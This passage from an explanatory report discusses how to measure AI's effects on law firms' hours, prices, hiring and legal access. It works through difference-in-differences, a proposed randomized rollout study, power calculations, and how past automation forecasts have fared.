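| 2 | Randomized trials of tasks | Whether a tool makes people faster or better | What firms do with the time saved |
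| 3 | Market data | What happened to hours, rates, jobs and spending | Why it happened |
| 4 | Usage logs | Which tasks people give to AI | Whether the work was good or saved time |
| 5 | Benchmarks | Whether a system can do a task under set conditions | Whether anyone uses it, and what checking costs |
| 6 | Surveys | What people believe, plan or say they do | Whether they are right |
| 7 | Company announcements | What a company wants others to hear | Whether the plan happened or worked |

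The ranking of evidence depends on the question. A benchmark is far better evidence than market data on whether an agent can write a due diligence memo, but even a careful trial of one task is weak evidence about prices.

Correlations in survey results are easy to mistake for causal effects. Thomson Reuters reports that firms with a visible AI strategy are 3.9 times as likely to get some return on AI as firms with no significant plans for it. Writing a strategy may help, but rich and well-run firms may be more likely both to write one and to get a return. A firm with a strategy also has people whose job is to find a return and report it.

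Announcements deserve more weight when they embarrass the company, such as an admission that an expensive tool saved no time. Researchers can also use announcements to find out when a firm started using AI, which they need to know to make a causal comparison.

### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Suppose 20 law firms start using AI to review leases in January 2027, and 20 similar firms don't. A researcher would:

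1. Measure the hours per lease in 2026. Both groups average ten.
2. Measure them again in 2027. The firms with AI average seven and the others nine.
3. Subtract each group's earlier figure from its later one, which gives −3 and −1.
4. Subtract the second change from the first: −3 − (−1) = −2.

AI saved an estimated two hours per lease. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the saving at three hours, but the time per lease also fell by one hour at firms without AI, perhaps because landlords adopted a standard form.

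The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. In the federal court study by Zhang and colleagues, the groups' earlier trends differed slightly, and adjusting for this made the estimated rise in self-representation somewhat smaller.

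A comparison can be unfair even when the history is clean. The firms with AI might have hired better managers in the same month they adopted it. Work can also move between the groups. If the firms with AI win the simple leases, the others are left with the hard ones, and their average might stay at ten hours instead of falling to nine. The estimated saving would then be three hours, even though AI saved only two on any given lease.

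Firms that adopt AI at different times create another problem. Say that AI saves two hours per lease in its first year and another two in its second, as lawyers learn to use it:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, which adopts in 2027 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Firm B, which adopts in 2028 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Between 2027 and 2028, both firms' hours fall by two. A researcher who used Firm A as the comparison for Firm B would conclude that AI had no effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each new adopter only with firms that have not adopted yet.

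### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks law firms' hours and invoices, matter by matter, as AI tools come into use. The data exist, because large companies use software to collect their law firms' invoices. *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017) used such records from the company Sky Analytics, including $2.31 billion of invoices from 2014. Each entry recorded the type of task and the lawyer's seniority. But Sky Analytics' customers changed from year to year, so Remus and Levy could not use the records to study trends. A new study would have to follow the same firms and clients over time.

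Large firms rarely give everyone a new tool on the same day, and the best test would make use of this. A firm with 40 teams could draw lots to decide which ten start in each quarter. Every team would have the tool within a year, and the teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Researchers should compare teams by when they got the tool, not by how much they used it, because lawyers who choose to use AI heavily may have easier work.

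For each matter, the study would record:

- hours by seniority, including the partner's review
- the fee on the invoice and the amount the client paid
- the quality of a sample of documents, as judged by outside lawyers who don't know which teams had AI

It would need a lot of matters, because the time they take varies so much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

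**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

If the standard deviation of the logarithm of hours is 1, and the researchers want to detect a change of about 10 percent (0.1 in logarithms), they need

2 × 7.84 × (1 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 matters

in each group. Leases resemble one another more than lawsuits do. If their standard deviation were 0.5, about 390 per group would be enough. The true numbers would be higher, because one team's matters tend to be alike.

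Time records are also less reliable than they look, since lawyers write them for clients to read. A research director at a large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike seeing much time spent on legal research, so lawyers may put it under another heading. That may be why research accounted for only 0.5 percent of recorded hours at the largest firms. A team using AI could likewise record ten hours for work that took seven. Researchers could check for this by comparing time records with software logs, or by looking at fixed-fee matters, where extra hours don't raise the bill.

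Confidentiality is probably the biggest obstacle. The billing company could remove names before researchers see the data, but firms and clients would still have to agree. Banks that already ask law firms how much time AI saves could accept bids only from firms that take part.

Randomly assigning access to an AI tool within one firm can show whether hours per matter fall, but it can't show what happens to market prices when every competitor has the same tool. To measure the effect on prices, researchers would need to study many firms that adopted AI at different times, and account for those firms having chosen when to start.

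### Tests for the six claims

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Data source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates legal tasks | Agents' drafts need no more correction than associates' drafts on the same new tasks | Scores stop rising, or lawyers find serious faults in drafts that pass | Private benchmarks that also test lawyers | Days to months |
| Lawyers spend fewer hours on each matter | Teams with AI spend less time on similar matters, including review, than teams still waiting for it | Review takes up the time saved on drafting | Time records for each matter | Months for a contract, years for a lawsuit |
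| Firms hire fewer junior lawyers | Heavy users of AI cut summer places more than similar firms with as much work | Heavy users recruit as many students as before | NALP and SurePoint counts, matched with firms' AI use | Up to a year for summer places, over two years for jobs |
| Prices fall | The same client pays less for the same kind of matter | Hours fall but the bill doesn't | Clients' billing records | Months, but clients rarely publish them |
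| Work moves between suppliers | In-house teams or AI-based firms gain share faster than before 2022 | Shares follow their old trends | Census surveys, company legal budgets | One to two years |
| More people get legal help | More people answer debt lawsuits, and more of them win or settle for less | Filings rise but results don't improve | State court records, household surveys | Months for filings, years for results |

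The figures published soonest are usually the least specific. Monthly job counts come out within weeks, and Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reports one from autumn 2026. But those 2,000 jobs could be for experienced lawyers, new graduates or secretaries. Thomson Reuters' quarterly reports on hours and rates take about six weeks, and the one for the last quarter of 2025 came out on 10 February. Those reports don't show what a particular client paid for a matter.

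A single result rarely settles a claim. If law firms that use AI heavily cut their summer associate classes in one year, the cause could be chance or a bad year for deals. AI would be a much better explanation if the cuts continued for three years while the firms' workload grew.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to automation by computers. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended those labels to the rest using nine traits, such as originality and persuasion. It rated paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk. A later British version put the chance of automation within 20 years at 66 percent for paralegals and 3.5 percent for solicitors, barristers and judges, according to Connelly, in *Solicitors and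 barristers among professionals least likely to be replaced by robots*.

Frey and Osborne say that they make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will be automated, though people often read their figures as forecasts of job losses. To test accuracy, they trained the algorithm on half of the 70 labels and checked whether it could predict the other half. This shows only that the algorithm could reproduce the judgments of the people who wrote the labels, not that it could predict which jobs would disappear.

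The ranking looks reasonable so far, because advertised paralegal vacancies in Britain have fallen while the number of solicitors has grown. But fewer vacancies don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and the prediction's 20-year period doesn't end until the mid-2030s.

Richard and Daniel Susskind made a bolder prediction in their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, that professions such as law were "on the brink of a period of fundamental and irreversible change", as Legal Cheek reports. Richard Susskind expected lawyers to become as redundant as tallow chandlers, who made candles from animal fat. Remus and Levy objected that pointing to an undefined future "defies proof or refutation". That is a fair criticism of the prediction about jobs. But the Susskinds also wrote that machines would take on many of the professions' tasks, and language models can now do a good deal of lawyers' research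 and drafting.

Remus and Levy made a more precise estimate. They divided lawyers' hours at the largest firms into three groups and assumed how much time technology would save in each:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Assumed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Document review in lawsuits | 4.1% | 85% |
| Partly structured work, such as due diligence and legal analysis | 39.7% | 19% |
| Mostly unstructured work, such as writing briefs and negotiating | 56.0% | 5% |

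Together these give

0.041 × 0.85 + 0.397 × 0.19 + 0.560 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent. Remus and Levy's own total, based on hours from 2014 alone, was 13 percent. They expected firms to take five years to adopt the technology, which works out at about 2.5 percent a year, according to the ABA Journal. The savings for the second and third groups came from studies of a bank and of electronic medical records, so they were educated guesses about law.

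*How much of what lawyers do can be automated* compares this with an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 23 percent of lawyers' time and 69 percent of paralegals'. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because McKinsey counted time that technology could save, while Remus and Levy tried to estimate how much it would save.

Remus and Levy's prediction is hard to test because it assumed that the amount of legal work would stay the same. Total hours change with the amount of work, and nobody publishes hours per matter. Their estimate for legal writing now looks too low. They expected technology to save 5 percent of the time lawyers spent on it, but six years later GPT-4 cut the time law students needed to draft a complaint by 24 percent.

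Legal writing was 11.4 percent of hours, so raising the assumed time saving for it to 24 percent adds only about two percentage points to the total (0.114 × 0.19 ≈ 0.022). If AI saved 24 percent on everything in the third group, including negotiation and court appearances, it would add about 11 points. A mistake about one task would therefore change the estimate fairly little, but a general improvement in what computers can do could change it much more.

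Thomson Reuters' January 2026 forecast is the easiest to grade. It predicted that growth in law firms' hours would slow from 2.4 percent at the end of 2025 to 1.7 percent in early 2026, then turn into declines of 0.4 to 0.7 percent. The forecast rested on general economic conditions. Companies were also planning tighter legal budgets, and surges in demand in 2007 and 2021 had come just before downturns.

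Early signs seemed to fit the prediction. Demand for deal work slowed at the end of 2025, and the Thomson Reuters analyst Bryce Engelland spoke of "real warning signs" in Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but ‘warning signs’ loom*. But hours rose 2.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and in the second they were on pace for the strongest year since 2021, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. A forecast that simply extended 2025's growth of 1.9 percent would have been more accurate.

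The forecast had a number, a date and a defined group of firms, so anyone could see that it failed. Its failure is little evidence about AI, because the forecast was about the economy. Thomson Reuters had also given the best argument against its own forecast, which was that trade disputes and changing regulations might keep clients calling their lawyers even in a weak economy.

### When the evidence is older than the tools

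Studies of AI take so long that they usually describe tools people have stopped using. If the time AI saves doubled every year, a 5 percent saving measured in 2024 would grow to 20 percent by 2026, when the study might come out. The drafting trials suggest that savings don't grow that regularly, but even slower growth would make an old estimate misleading.

If a 2023 model could draft a usable complaint, current models almost certainly can too, but a finding that AI could not do something may be out of date within months. Findings about people and rules, such as who may sign a court filing, hold until the people or rules change, even if models improve.

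Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the same test. A firm could set aside 50 finished matters and, each year, give the same early tasks from them to a new group of associates using the latest tool. It would time both the associates' work and the partner's review. The results would show whether savings were still growing, which a single large trial can't. Over time, though, the old matters would become less typical of the firm's work.

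Studies that find no effect can also be out of date by the time they are published. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported no clear shift of lawyers into in-house departments, but their employment data end in 2024. Their result is decent evidence that companies had not moved lawyers in-house on a massive scale using the tools available by then.

How much this says about 2030 depends on whether a shift by then should already have been visible in 2024. Take someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a large shift by 2030. They believe that, if it is coming, there was a 20 percent chance of seeing it in the 2024 data. If it isn't coming, there was still a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. After a null result, the probability of a large shift should be

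(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

so it falls only from 50 to 46 percent. If there had been an 80 percent chance of seeing the shift by 2024, the same result would lower the probability to about 17 percent. The first case seems closer to the truth, because companies did not yet have today's agents.

Past data can show how unusual a forecast is. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal services industry rose by about 0.7 points a year in the 2010s. To get from 29 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2030, it would have to rise by 1.8 points a year, about two and a half times as fast. That could happen, but anyone who predicts it should explain what would cause the acceleration. Predictions that don't specify an amount are harder to test. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, 52 percent of corporate legal respondents expected more work to move in-house within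 five years, and they could be right even if the share rose by only a tenth of a point.

### Will institutions slow AI down?

Curl and colleagues expect change to be slow even if AI becomes very capable, because firms have to reorganise their work and train people, and regulators and courts also take time to act. The history of LegalZoom, which prepares routine legal documents online, supports this view. Customers in Missouri sued it in 2011 for practising law without a licence, North Carolina's bar imposed conditions on its business in 2015, and a New Jersey plaintiff brought a similar class action as recently as 2024.

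Others expect AI to improve so much that past technologies will be a poor guide. Curl and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicts systems "smarter than humans by 2030", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compares future models to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Both lead companies that sell AI, and neither remark is about law firms. Curl and colleagues also cite a lawyer who predicts that AI could "replace traditional lawyers by 2035".

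The best argument for an abrupt change in the industry is that expert-level AI could remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier tools. A law firm had to reorganise its files and train its staff before it could use document-review software. An AI that works like an experienced associate could read the files as they are, ask questions and learn the firm's habits. Clients could also use the AI themselves if their law firm wouldn't.

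Writing for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins describe how law firms and the big accounting firms tried for years to combine legal advice with consulting. The firms ran into clashing professional cultures, the ban on non-lawyer ownership and the difficulty of growing without outside investors. AI can't change the ownership rule, but Roberts and Wilkins think it removes some of the other barriers, because agents can do the high-volume work and the different professions can share one digital workspace.

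The disagreement is largely about which obstacles matter most. Expert-level AI would speed firms up a great deal if they are slow because their tools make mistakes and their staff don't know how to use them. It would help much less if the delay comes from a judge having to read the brief or a licensed lawyer having to take responsibility for the advice. Legislatures can change licensing rules, but usually not in the few months between one model and the next.

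Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may have kept from moving work in-house because AI still can't complete complex assignments reliably. If so, the slow pace of change so far doesn't show whether institutions would hold back an AI that can do the whole job, since no such AI has been available yet.

Routine contract review inside a company would be a good test of whether organisations or rules do more to slow the adoption of AI. The company's own lawyers decide how to do the work, need no court's approval and don't bill by the hour. If AI agents became as reliable as those lawyers, but the hours spent on each contract had hardly fallen two years later, that would be strong evidence that organisations change slowly even when no rule prevents them from changing faster. If the hours fell by half while lawsuits took as long as ever, the courts and professional rules would be the more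 likely obstacle.
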